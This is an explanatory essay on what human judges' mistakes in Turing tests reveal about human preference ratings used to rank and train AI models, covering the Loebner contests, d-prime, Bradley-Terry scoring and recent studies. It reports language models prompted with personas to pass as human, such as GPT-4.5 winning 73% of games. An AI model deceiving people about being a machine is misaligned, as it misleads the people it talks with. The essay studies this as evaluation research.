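# What human judges mistaking people for machines reveals about human-rated AI evaluations

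## What do a Turing test and a preference rating ask of a human judge?

In a Turing test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with hidden parties and tries to work out which are people and which are machines. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports games in which each judge chatted with a person and a language model side by side. When the model was GPT-4.5, instructed to play a young introvert, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, and each time they also judged a real person to be a machine. This supports Jones and Bergen's argument that the test measures human behaviour and inference at least as much as it measures machines.

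People routinely make comparable judgements in AI development. They read two answers from AI systems and say which is better, and developers use those choices to rank models and train new ones. It is hard to establish how often these raters are wrong. The organisers of a Turing test can count the judges' mistakes, so those mistakes should interest anyone who relies on human ratings.

### Turing's game and its formats

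Alan Turing proposed the game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a version played only by people. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator who knows them only as X and Y questions them in writing and has to say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully, but she couldn't settle the matter by saying she was the woman, because the man could say the same. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. So he expected judges to make mistakes when both players were human, and he used the rate of those mistakes as the standard for judging the machine.

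Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Some later organisers turned this forecast into a pass mark. In *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, Warwick and Shah (2016) describe 150 games at the Royal Society in London in 2014, in which they tested whether a machine could cause a wrong identification more than 30% of the time.

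Turing called the hidden parties "witnesses", and the word is still used for both people and machines. His paper also mentions a simpler game without the woman's part, in which the interrogator questions a single witness, as in an oral examination. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a discussion for BBC radio, replaces the lone interrogator with a jury. Each juror would judge many times, and sometimes the witness would be a man. The game needs some human witnesses because otherwise a juror could answer "machine" every time without listening and never be wrong.

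Most modern Turing tests follow one of two formats. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a person or a machine. A witness's pass rate is the share of its games in which the judge calls it human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for the most humanlike chatbot that began in 1991, has used both formats. Its judges questioned one hidden party at a time until 2003 and pairs in parallel from 2004, according to *From the buzzing in Turing's head to machine intelligence contests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010).

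Jones and Bergen expect the three-party game to be harder for a machine. Judges can compare the machine with a real person instead of with their own idea of how people write. They also know that exactly one of the two witnesses is human, whereas a judge who talks to one witness at a time may start calling them all human or all machines. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges had both conversations open on a split screen, then chose the witness they thought was human, stated their confidence and gave a reason.

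The hidden human's task varies between tests. Jones and Bergen's human witnesses competed with the machine to seem human. Warwick and Shah asked theirs only to be themselves and to keep their identity private. In the experiment behind *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), the hidden human had to convince the judge that they were human and also help expose the AI, and the researchers promised both the judge and the hidden human a bonus for a correct identification. This is close to the role Turing gave the woman in his imitation game. A hidden human with no reason to make an effort probably gives the judge less evidence, so error rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

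### Two ways to be wrong

The confederate effect occurs when a judge mistakes a hidden human for a machine. The name comes from the Loebner contests, whose organisers called the hidden humans confederates, and Warwick and Shah credit the term to a 2005 paper by Shah and Henry. The opposite mistake, taking a machine for a person, is called the ELIZA effect, after a rule-following chatbot of the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. In its wider sense, the phrase covers any case of people crediting a simple program with human understanding. In a Turing test, it applies whenever a judge takes a machine for a person, whatever the reason. Some judges in Jones and Bergen's games picked ELIZA over a real person because it seemed too rude or too sarcastic to be an AI, which is hardly crediting it with understanding.

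In a two-party test, a judge can mistake a machine for a human without also mistaking a human for a machine, or the reverse. In a three-party test with a forced choice, a judge who picks the machine as the human always makes both mistakes, because the other party is then labelled the machine. Warwick and Shah avoided this at the Royal Society by letting judges mark each party separately as human, machine or unsure, even though the judges knew that each pair held one person and one machine.

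The share of correct verdicts is a poor summary of how well a judge does. In a two-party test where half the witnesses are people, a judge who always says "human" is right half the time but has no ability to tell people from machines. This judge never mistakes a person for a machine (the confederate effect) and always mistakes a machine for a person (the ELIZA effect). Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells the two apart, from response bias, which is how far the judge leans toward one verdict regardless of the witness. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), compares how often judges call machines "machine" with how often they call people "machine", and is zero when the rates are equal. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) recomputed its comparison of judges with d′ because raw accuracy had mixed spotting AIs with recognizing humans, but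 the change made no meaningful difference to the results.

An experiment on group work illustrates both quantities. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked online in groups of three, some of which included undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure". They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the real people as AI. Because these rates are so close, sensitivity was barely above zero (0.117, with a margin of error that includes zero). The participants also leaned toward "human". Excluding the "not sure" answers, 44% of the teammates were AI, but only 35% of the verdicts were "AI". That lean is unsurprising when nothing has made people suspicious. A judge in a Turing test knows from the start that there may be a machine,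 and might well lean the other way.

Judges who must choose which of two witnesses is human can't call both human, but they can still favor a position, such as the left-hand window or whichever answer they read first. People who compare two AI answers can have the same bias.

The distinction also helps explain the 73% result. Judges who could see no difference between GPT-4.5 and a person would have picked it as the human in about half of the games. They picked it in 73%, so they were responding to some real difference but mislabeling it. Jones and Bergen accept that, in one sense, GPT-4.5 therefore failed a test of indistinguishability. They suggest that judges compare each witness with an internal model of how humans behave, and that a machine can fit this model better than a particular person does.

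### From a preference to a score

Lambert gives a typical rating task in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models. Two models receive the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and a rater chooses the better poem. The record of that choice is a preference label. Lambert says developers use these labels when there is no right answer. They can check a sum or run a program's tests, but they have no such check for which of two tones is kinder.

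The form of the question differs between projects. Raters for the early versions of Anthropic's model Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer. Arena, a public leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena, has let its visitors declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice reduces the labels to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training on them. This removes much of the detail, because a slight preference for A then counts the same as a strong one.

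To get from many such choices to a ranking, statisticians commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns every competitor a score s, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1, exp(-1) is about 0.37, and the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap. Equal scores give 50%. In practice, the statistician starts with the recorded choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable.

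A leaderboard gives each model one score and ranks the models by it. Developers apply the same formula to individual answers when they build a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score. They adjust the reward model until the gaps between its scores match the choices that raters made, then use it in place of the raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model toward answers that score highly. The reward model can score far more answers than any team of people could read, including answers unlike those the raters saw.

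The formula has no term for the rater, so a careful choice, a coin toss and a choice made for an irrelevant reason all enter it in the same way. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the procedure works as intended only if each rater has a preference, the rating task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal where raters disagree. The paper accepts that these conditions sometimes hold, but argues that researchers have put great effort into what happens to the labels after they are collected and much less into whether the labels are preferences at all.

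### Agreement and correctness

Ratings are reliable when different raters give the same item the same score, or when one rater gives it the same score twice. They are valid when they measure what they are supposed to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found unreliable ratings in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of AI answers on a scale from 1 to 100. One rater saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help. The rater presumably had no opinion about such a bland greeting but had to enter a number anyway.

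Researchers usually begin with agreement between raters, because they can calculate it from the labels alone. The raw percentage overstates how well raters agree, since two people who guess will often give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Suppose two raters judge the same pairs of answers, each prefers the left-hand answer half the time, and they agree on 73% of the pairs. Two people tossing coins would agree on 50%, so kappa is (0.73 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.23/0.50 = 0.46, a little under half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. When both raters lean heavily toward the same verdict, chance agreement is higher, and the same 73% gives a lower kappa.

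Validity is harder to establish. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", a word used in many instructions to raters. One rater understands it as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and another as something one can act on. Each may be consistent enough to pass a check that repeats the same items a month later, but their labels measure different things. If most raters share one reading, they will agree with one another and kappa will be high, even if the developer meant something else by the word.

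Turing tests also have a validity problem. If Jones and Bergen are right that judges compare witnesses with an internal model of human behaviour, a high win rate is evidence that a witness fits that model, and how much the fit depends on intelligence remains an open question.

Random errors differ from rater to rater, so they tend to cancel as more ratings are collected. If each of 101 raters independently has only a 60% chance of picking the better of two answers, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors, which most raters make in the same direction, remain no matter how many ratings are collected. If most people prefer the more confident of two answers when the hesitant one is correct, 101 raters will endorse the wrong answer with more apparent certainty than three would.

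Ghafouri and colleagues describe reward modelling as assuming that rating errors cancel out, but they present evidence that inconsistent ratings can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a collection in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. Part of this gap may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters could look steadier than they are. Even so, leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

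Labels alone cannot show how much of the agreement between raters comes from shared error. Measuring that requires knowing the right answer, and the organisers of a Turing test know who was typing. They can mark every verdict as right or wrong, count the confederate effect and the ELIZA effect separately where the format allows, and count how often several judges made the same mistake about the same witness. The confederate effect is particularly useful here. A judge who takes a machine for a person may have been fooled by skilful imitation, but that cannot explain why a judge in a two-party test takes a person for a machine. The hidden human may have been terse or odd, but the false verdict came from the judge's idea of what people and machines are like.

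Researchers can also find out whether a judge had any chance of being right, but only if they know the right answer. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge can be wrong either because human and machine texts are indistinguishable or because the judge misses the clues. They showed people a short story with two written responses to it, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked them to pick out either the human response or the AI one. A simple statistical model based on text features such as length and punctuation separated human responses from those of GPT-5 with 92.5% accuracy. The human judges had a d′ of 0.77 when asked for the AI response and only 0.27 when asked for the human one. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it acted as the judge. So the responses did contain clues, but people used them badly. People also did worse when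 asked for the human response, even though identifying either response in a pair identifies the other. The study used single written responses, so judges couldn't ask follow-up questions as they could in a conversation.

Most preference labels have no such record. Lambert notes some exceptions, since a developer can pair a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one, or ask for an answer entirely in lower case and have a program check the letters. Raters are mainly needed where such checks aren't possible. If two judges in a Turing test give opposite verdicts on the same witness, one of them is wrong, but two raters who prefer different goldfish poems may just have different tastes. Raters who agree can also be wrong. A hundred of them may prefer the worse of two explanations of a tax rule because it reads more smoothly, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless someone who knows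 the rule checks the explanations.

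## How often did judges in the Loebner contests and their successors take people for machines?

Judges took people for machines at the first Loebner contest, in 1991, and still did so at the Royal Society in 2014. The most complete count, from 1991, gives a rate of 15%. Partial counts from later events are consistent with that rate or a higher one. The programs in these contests were crude by today's standards, so their skill probably does little to explain why judges mistook people for machines.

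### 1991: too much Shakespeare

The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded the prize, and Robert Epstein of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies organised the event. Shieber (1994), who was a referee in the room where the hidden humans sat, describes the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

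The organisers recruited judges and hidden humans through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special expertise in computer science. They did not think any program could succeed at Turing's original game, so they limited each hidden party to a single topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile", which ruled out typing gibberish to see whether the hidden party repeated it. They had planned for four hidden humans, but the rented computers failed, and after almost two hours they went ahead with two humans and six programs. Each of the ten judges had about seven minutes with each party instead of fifteen.

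Each judge ranked the eight parties from least to most human, then drew a line across the ranking to separate the computers from the people. Only the ranking decided the prize, but the lines give 80 verdicts on whether a party was a computer or a person.

Three judges took Cynthia Clay, whose topic was Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. When asked why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", Clay had answered "His brooding", which should have counted as some evidence that she was human. Ford, Glymour and Hayes, quoted in Shah and Warwick's survey of machine-intelligence contests, give a similar reason: some judges thought the woman wrote long, well-made paragraphs too fast and with too few typing errors.

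Shieber mentions no such mistake about the other hidden human, Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing. That makes three wrong verdicts out of 20 on people, or 15%. The judges made eight wrong verdicts out of 60 on the programs, or 13%. Five of the eight went to the winner, Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation" and which often repeated the judges' own sentences with the pronouns swapped. So the judges were wrong about people roughly as often as about programs, even though their average rankings put both women above all six programs.

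Shieber thought that the instructions had distorted the verdicts. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of the parties were human and at least two were computers. With four humans, a judge could have mistaken one or two for computers and still identified two humans correctly. But two had dropped out, leaving only Clay and Gozo, so a judge who took either woman for a computer had to call at least one program human to follow the instructions. A judge could still call a program human without mistaking either woman for a computer. Shieber suggested that the instructions might account for one or two of the errors.

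Epstein replied in a letter to a member of the prize committee. He wrote that two of the ten judges had ignored the instructions and drawn the line after one entry. Three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the humans, which suggests that they weren't just filling a quota. Two judges had mistaken a confederate for a computer. The instructions could have forced a judge to call a computer human in only two cases. Shieber answered that this last concession was his point.

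They disagreed little about the programs, where two of the eight verdicts were suspect. The rule matters less for the verdicts on people than the exchange might suggest, and it doesn't explain the verdicts against Clay. It required each judge to call a minimum number of parties human, which if anything helped her. It also required each judge to call at least two parties computers, but with six programs to choose from, that could not have hurt her.

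Shieber reports that three judges misclassified Clay as a computer, but Epstein reports that two judges mistook a confederate for one, which gives a rate of 10%. Epstein may have meant the judges who drew the line between computers and humans after one entry. If they left only one party on the human side, each of them must have called at least one real person a computer.

### 2003: a few very low scores

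The contest changed a good deal over the next decade. Loebner dropped the restriction to one topic in 1995, and the time for each conversation ranged from five minutes to more than twenty, according to Shah and Warwick. The error rates from different years therefore could not be properly compared, even if all of them were available.

At the University of Surrey in 2003, nine judges each spent five minutes with two hidden humans and eight programs. They knew only that at least one human and at least one machine were present. They scored each party from 1 ("definitely a machine") to 5, with 4 meaning "probably a human". Shah and Henry report in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* that the hidden woman averaged 3.867 and the hidden man 3.667, both above the winning program but below "probably a human".

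The judges differed more than those averages suggest. On the whole they leaned the right way, but a few were confidently wrong. The man's scores include at least one 1 and a 2, and the other seven average about 4.3. The woman's include at least one 1, and the other eight average about 4.2. One judge called the man "definitely a machine" and gave the program Jabberwock a 4, but most later readers of the two transcripts rejected those verdicts.

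At least three of the 18 scores for people (17%) were 2 or lower. Data for the following years are limited because the contests from 2004 to 2009 had only four judges each, except in 2008, and nobody recorded any scores in 2007.

### 2008: judges who thought they were right

The University of Reading hosted the 2008 contest. Loebner preferred conversations of more than twenty minutes with two parties in parallel, but Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick, who proposed the Reading format, thought the machines were not ready for that and chose five minutes, as Shah (2008) explained on her blog. More usefully, Shah also included some pairs of two humans and some of two machines among the ordinary pairs of one human and one machine. She recalls in Cambridge University Press' *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (2016) that this was a first for a practical Turing test. When both parties are human,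 any verdict of "machine" is a confederate effect, and a judge who assumes that every pair contains one human and one machine is bound to call one of them a machine.

Shah and Warwick (2010) report in *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* that no machine reached Turing's 30% in the paired games. The argument afterwards was about the judges. Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009), who had been judges themselves, published an evaluation of the contest, *Turing's imitation game*, whose subtitle calls the game an impossible challenge for "all machines and some judges". The organisers went back to their transcripts and replied that Floridi and his colleagues were among the judges who had failed.

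Floridi's group took part in nine of the 96 games in the final. The organisers, Shah and Warwick (2010), report in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* that the group mistook a machine for a human and a human for a machine on several occasions, and that fewer than 56% of its identifications were correct. That fits five right answers out of nine, or ten out of eighteen if each hidden party counts separately. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least five out of nine right half the time.

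Nine games are far too few to establish that these judges were only guessing, and the charge comes from organisers answering criticism of their own event. Shah and Warwick's more important claim is that the judges did not notice their mistakes and wrote their evaluation assuming that their identifications had been correct. These were academics who had thought about the contest carefully enough to publish on it, yet somebody else had to find their mistakes by checking their verdicts against a record of who had been typing.

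### 2012: Bletchley Park

Warwick and Shah ran a larger event on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, at Bletchley Park, where he had worked as a codebreaker. Thirty judges played 180 five-minute games with 25 hidden humans and five machines. Shah, Warwick and colleagues report in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* that 60 games had a person and a machine side by side, 30 had two people, 30 had two machines, 30 had a machine alone and 30 had a person alone. Judges thus had to label a real person 150 times. The organisers had asked the hidden humans to be themselves and not to help the machines by sounding like one.

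To find out which format was harder for a machine, Shah and colleagues analysed the 90 games with exactly one machine. When the machine was alone, judges called it human in five of 30 games and were unsure in two more. When it sat beside a person, they called it human in eight of 60 games. In four of those eight they called both parties human, and in the other four they called the person a machine.

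One of the double errors shows that a person could be taken for a machine after ordinary small talk. The judge marked the machine as the human after it said that its guinea pig squealed Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" every morning. The person marked as the machine had said that they saw *Avengers Assemble* the previous weekend, that it was "just a bit of fun", and that they preferred the train to a bike.

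Four games out of 60 is 7%, but this is a minimum. The tally includes only games in which the judge was wrong about the machine, so it omits any in which the judge correctly identified the machine but called the person a machine too.

Two further papers examine the mistakes themselves. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) prints and analyses a selection of transcripts in which judges took people for machines. *Some Implications of a Sample of Practical Turing Tests* (Warwick, Shah and Moor, 2013) discusses six conversations, picked for their unexpected results from more than 150 games. Both are useful for seeing what a misjudged person sounds like, but they can't supply a rate because the transcripts were chosen for their mistakes.

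Warwick and Shah mention in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that Warwick himself was one of the hidden humans in 2012, and that none of his six judges called him human. One judge declared him definitely a machine after a conversation in which he alluded to *The Good Life*, a British television series that the judge didn't seem to know. The other five may have marked him as a machine or as "unsure". If all six chose "machine", he alone accounts for four percentage points of the error rate over the 150 verdicts.

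### 2014: one program, several failure rates

The Royal Society games on 6 and 7 June 2014 became famous because of Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Thirty judges played five games each, and every game paired one person with one of the five machines, a different one each time. Shah's *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014), a blog post written within days of the event, lists a member of the House of Lords, a vet, students and journalists among the judges and hidden humans. It reports that a third of the judges scored Eugene as human.

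The fuller account is in Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, and it is less simple. Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine, which is 33% and above the 30% that the organisers took as Turing's pass mark. But these ten include judges who marked Eugene "unsure". Going through the games one by one, six judges called the program human and four were unsure. If only a verdict of "human" counts as being fooled, the rate is 20%, and Eugene fails. (It might even be five judges, because in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* one of the six appears as unsure.)

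Some of the chatbots in Warwick's tests occasionally broke down and said nothing. Warwick told Live Science's *Flaw detected in Turing test* that no judge could then say the silent party was a machine. Because the organisers' rule counts "unsure" against the judge, a silent machine passes, and Warwick accepted that a rock could pass in the same way.

The rate goes up again if the verdict on the person also has to be right. Three more judges recognised Eugene as a machine but did not identify the person beside it as human. Judges 9 and 14 called the person a machine, and judge 11 was unsure. That makes 13 failures among 30 judges, or 43%. (*The Future of Human-Machine Communications* gives 45%, but no whole number of judges out of 30 gives that figure.) Warwick and Shah prefer 33%, because they take Turing's phrase "the right identification" to refer only to the machine. But Turing's interrogator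 had to say which party was which, and a judge who calls both machines has not done that.

Both figures are defensible, depending on their purpose. The three extra judges had recognized Eugene as a machine, so it would be strange to credit the program with their mistakes. The 43% is the better figure for assessing how well the judges did.

Some individual verdicts were also contradictory. The organisers had asked all the judges to confirm by email that they understood each pair held one person and one machine. Judges 9 and 14 still labelled both members of a pair as machines, and at least two other judges labelled both as human. Judge 16 correctly identified Eugene as a machine but gave it 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

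In at least four of these 30 games (13%), the judge called the hidden human a machine. Those judges were 9 and 14, and two of the ten who had failed to identify Eugene. Every judge met Eugene exactly once, so these games aren't a selection of bad cases, but they are only a fifth of the 150 games. Warwick and Shah write that judges took people for machines on several other occasions. They do not count those in that paper, where they say they are less interested in that kind of mistake.

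### How far the counts can be trusted

| Event | Verdicts on real people | Verdicts of "machine" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, whole contest | 20 | 3 (2 according to Epstein) | 15% (10%) |
| 2003, whole contest | 18 | at least 3 scores of 2 or lower | at least 17% |
| 2012, pairs of one person and one machine | 60 | at least 4 | at least 7% |
| 2014, Eugene Goostman's games | 30 | at least 4 | at least 13% |

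Warwick told Live Science that judges class humans as machines "very often". A reasonable guess from the table is about one verdict in seven, which is often enough to matter but perhaps not what most people would mean by "very often". The uncounted games could change the estimate for 2012 and 2014.

The samples are very small. Even if the 20 verdicts of 1991 had been independent, three mistakes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. They were not independent, because all three mistakes concerned the same woman, Clay, talking about the same subject. A contest with two hidden humans mostly measures how those two people come across to the judges. If Clay had chosen a different subject, the figure for 1991 might have been zero.

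The later events had more hidden humans, but these were volunteers with little reason to try hard. In 2014 they were unpaid, and some were terse. If they had had something to gain, judges might have mistaken them for machines less often. The rule against giving personal details also removed much of what a stranger would normally use to seem real.

It is unclear what the 2014 judges could see when they decided, because Warwick and Shah give two different accounts. In *Can machines think?*, they write that judges could see both complete transcripts before giving a verdict. In the article they published a year later, they write that the screen cut off and judges had to rely on instinct and first impressions. The difference matters because the task is easier if judges can reread the five minutes of conversation instead of having to remember it.

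### Do fallible judges spoil the test?

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford raised the general objection in a 1995 conference paper, *Turing test considered harmful*. They argued that Turing set no conditions for the judge, even though the result depends crucially on how clever, knowledgeable and insightful the judge is. Warwick and Shah quote the objection but reject it, because they see the human judge as a critical part of the test and not a weak point. For them, the question is how a machine's conversation compares with a person's in another person's judgment. Elsewhere they describe the use of human judges as "an important indicator of human imperfections".

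This is a weak defence of the test as a measure of machines. If one of the ten judges who took Eugene for a human had recognised it as a machine, the same program would have scored nine out of 30. That is exactly 30%, and passing required more than 30%, so the headlines would not have reported a pass. Hayes and Ford are right that a pass rate depends on the judges' ability as well as the machine's, and a cleverer panel would have produced a different result.

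The reply is much better as a reason to study the judges. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the first prize committee, predicted early on that the contest would teach little about AI for a long time but might teach something about social psychology. Shieber, who quotes this remark, was unconvinced, because nobody had designed the 1991 contest as a controlled experiment and a large literature already covered how people behave when they communicate through computers.

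He had a point about 1991, when the number of hidden humans depended on which rented computers worked. Later organisers partly answered his criticism with fixed times, larger panels and control games. The 30 games at Bletchley Park in which a judge questioned just one person came closest in these contests to the experiment Dennett hoped for, because there was no machine to confuse the judge.

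## Are people still taken for machines when the rival is a language model?

People are still taken for machines, probably more often than in the Loebner contests. In most tests since 2023 in which judges assessed one hidden party at a time, they mistook about three in ten people for machines, roughly twice the rate of the Loebner era. When judges had to decide which of two hidden parties was the person and which was a language model with a well-written prompt, they were often wrong in at least half of the games. These two error rates can be compared only after some simple arithmetic puts them on one scale.

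### One witness at a time

The first large count of people mistaken for machines came from an online game that the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened in 2023. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month. Players recognised bots 60% of the time and people 73% of the time, so they mistook real people for bots 27% of the time.

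There were enough games that chance is not a concern, but the rules complicate the result. Both players in a pair were guessing, with neither assigned to be the witness, and some posed as bots for fun, using phrases such as "As an AI language model". In a sample of 100,000 conversations, partners recognised players who used AI-like phrases as human 75% of the time, slightly more often than average, so these phrases do not seem to explain the 27%. Copying replies from earlier games against bots worked better. Jannai and colleagues found this common among the players whom others most often took for bots, but they do not give the number of games it affected. Partners recognised rude or vulgar players as human 87% of the time, and overly polite ones only 69% of the time.

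Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran their first test on a public website too. People passed as human in 66% of games, and in 63% of first games, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* Jones and Bergen followed it in 2024 with a controlled version, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They randomly assigned 402 judges to a single five-minute conversation with a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, about 100 judges to each. The pass rates were 67% for people, 54% for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for ELIZA. Judges therefore took a third of the people for machines, plus or minus about nine percentage points.

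Only a quarter of the witnesses were people, yet the judges called nearly half of all witnesses human, so excessive suspicion does not explain this result. If the judges had known the true proportion, they would have had reason to say "machine" more often and would probably have misjudged even more people.

Judges who felt surer of their verdicts were more often right about ELIZA but more often wrong about human witnesses.

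Jones and Bergen attribute the low pass rate for people to changing expectations. Once judges think machines are good, they stop treating fluency as proof that a stranger is a person. This explanation fits the rise in people being mistaken for machines since the Loebner contests, but the contests differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether it is right. The later conference version, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), adds a second experiment with undergraduates, in which people passed 71% of the time and GPT-4o, a newer model given the same prompt, passed 77%.

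A test with voices shows more clearly that judges can mistake people for machines even when the machines are unconvincing. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 participants listened to recordings of short conversations and decided whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. None of the nine voice systems came close to passing, and the highest success rate was 31%. Yet listeners called the human speaker a machine 30% of the time in Chinese and 13% of the time in English. The combined rate was also about 30%, which suggests that nearly all the verdicts were on Chinese recordings and the English figure rests on very few.

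The listeners could not ask questions. The researchers had also evened out the pauses, and they had discarded many human conversations in which the speakers interrupted each other, because most of the voice systems could not interrupt. These changes probably removed some of what makes people sound human.

The rate is similar in group chats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI agents talked together and then tried to work out which of the others were human. The human judges failed to recognise 34% of the people as human. Half of the participants they labelled human were AI agents, even though people's messages averaged 5.3 words and the agents' were more than three times as long.

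### A person and a model side by side

The 73% win rate for GPT-4.5 comes from the three-party games that Jones and Bergen published in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. As judges, they met one machine from each of four groups:

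- a baseline, either ELIZA or GPT-4o
- GPT-4.5 or Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with a minimal prompt
- LLaMa-3.1 with a persona prompt
- GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt

The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

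| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Wins in all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 47 of 123 (38%) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 50 of 141 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 31 of 133 (23%) |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 27 of 125 (22%) |

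ELIZA served as a check on the judges, because a win rate near 50% could mean either that a machine was indistinguishable from a person or that the judges weren't trying. Against ELIZA, judges picked the real person 77% of the time, so they could tell the difference when the machine was bad enough. In both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. The same was true of LLaMa-3.1 with the persona on Prolific, but among the students its win rate was indistinguishable from 50%. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

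The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, whichever machine they faced. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could test witnesses on shared knowledge, such as current slang or places to eat on campus. The students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of their games with it.

A third experiment gave Prolific participants 15 minutes and did not let judges finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The experiment had 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. Judges again did no better than chance against either language model. GPT-5's lead over the people it faced was marginally significant.

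In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe another three-party test, held in Finland. They expected Finnish judges to do better than chance, because models learn from much less Finnish text than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. Each of the 36 participants acted as both judge and witness. A judge typed a question, saw the answers of a person and of ChatGPT 5.2 together, and chose between them. After at least three such rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 (44%) mistook the person for the machine, and three were too uncertain to count. The sample is small, so 17 right answers out of 33 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to about 70%.

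### Putting the rates on one scale

Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games called a real person the machine in 479 of 1,023 games (47%). They had to call one of the two witnesses a machine even if both seemed perfectly human, so every win for the machine was also a mistake about a person. The same judge might well have passed that person in a two-party test. The rate also depends on how many games the experimenters give to strong models and how many to ELIZA. For both reasons, the 47% does not show that the confederate effect has tripled since the contests.

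The sensitivity measure d′ allows a fairer comparison. The usual calculation assumes that each witness makes some impression of humanness on the judge and that these impressions vary from game to game along a bell curve. Then d′ is the distance between the average person and the average machine, in standard deviations. In a two-party test, the judge says "human" when the impression passes a certain threshold. If 67% of people pass, the average person lies 0.44 standard deviations above the threshold. If 54% of GPT-4's games pass, its average lies 0.10 above. Writing z for the step that turns a percentage into a distance:

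d′ = z(0.67) - z(0.54) = 0.44 - 0.10 = 0.34

The threshold cancels out, so it doesn't matter how trusting the judge is.

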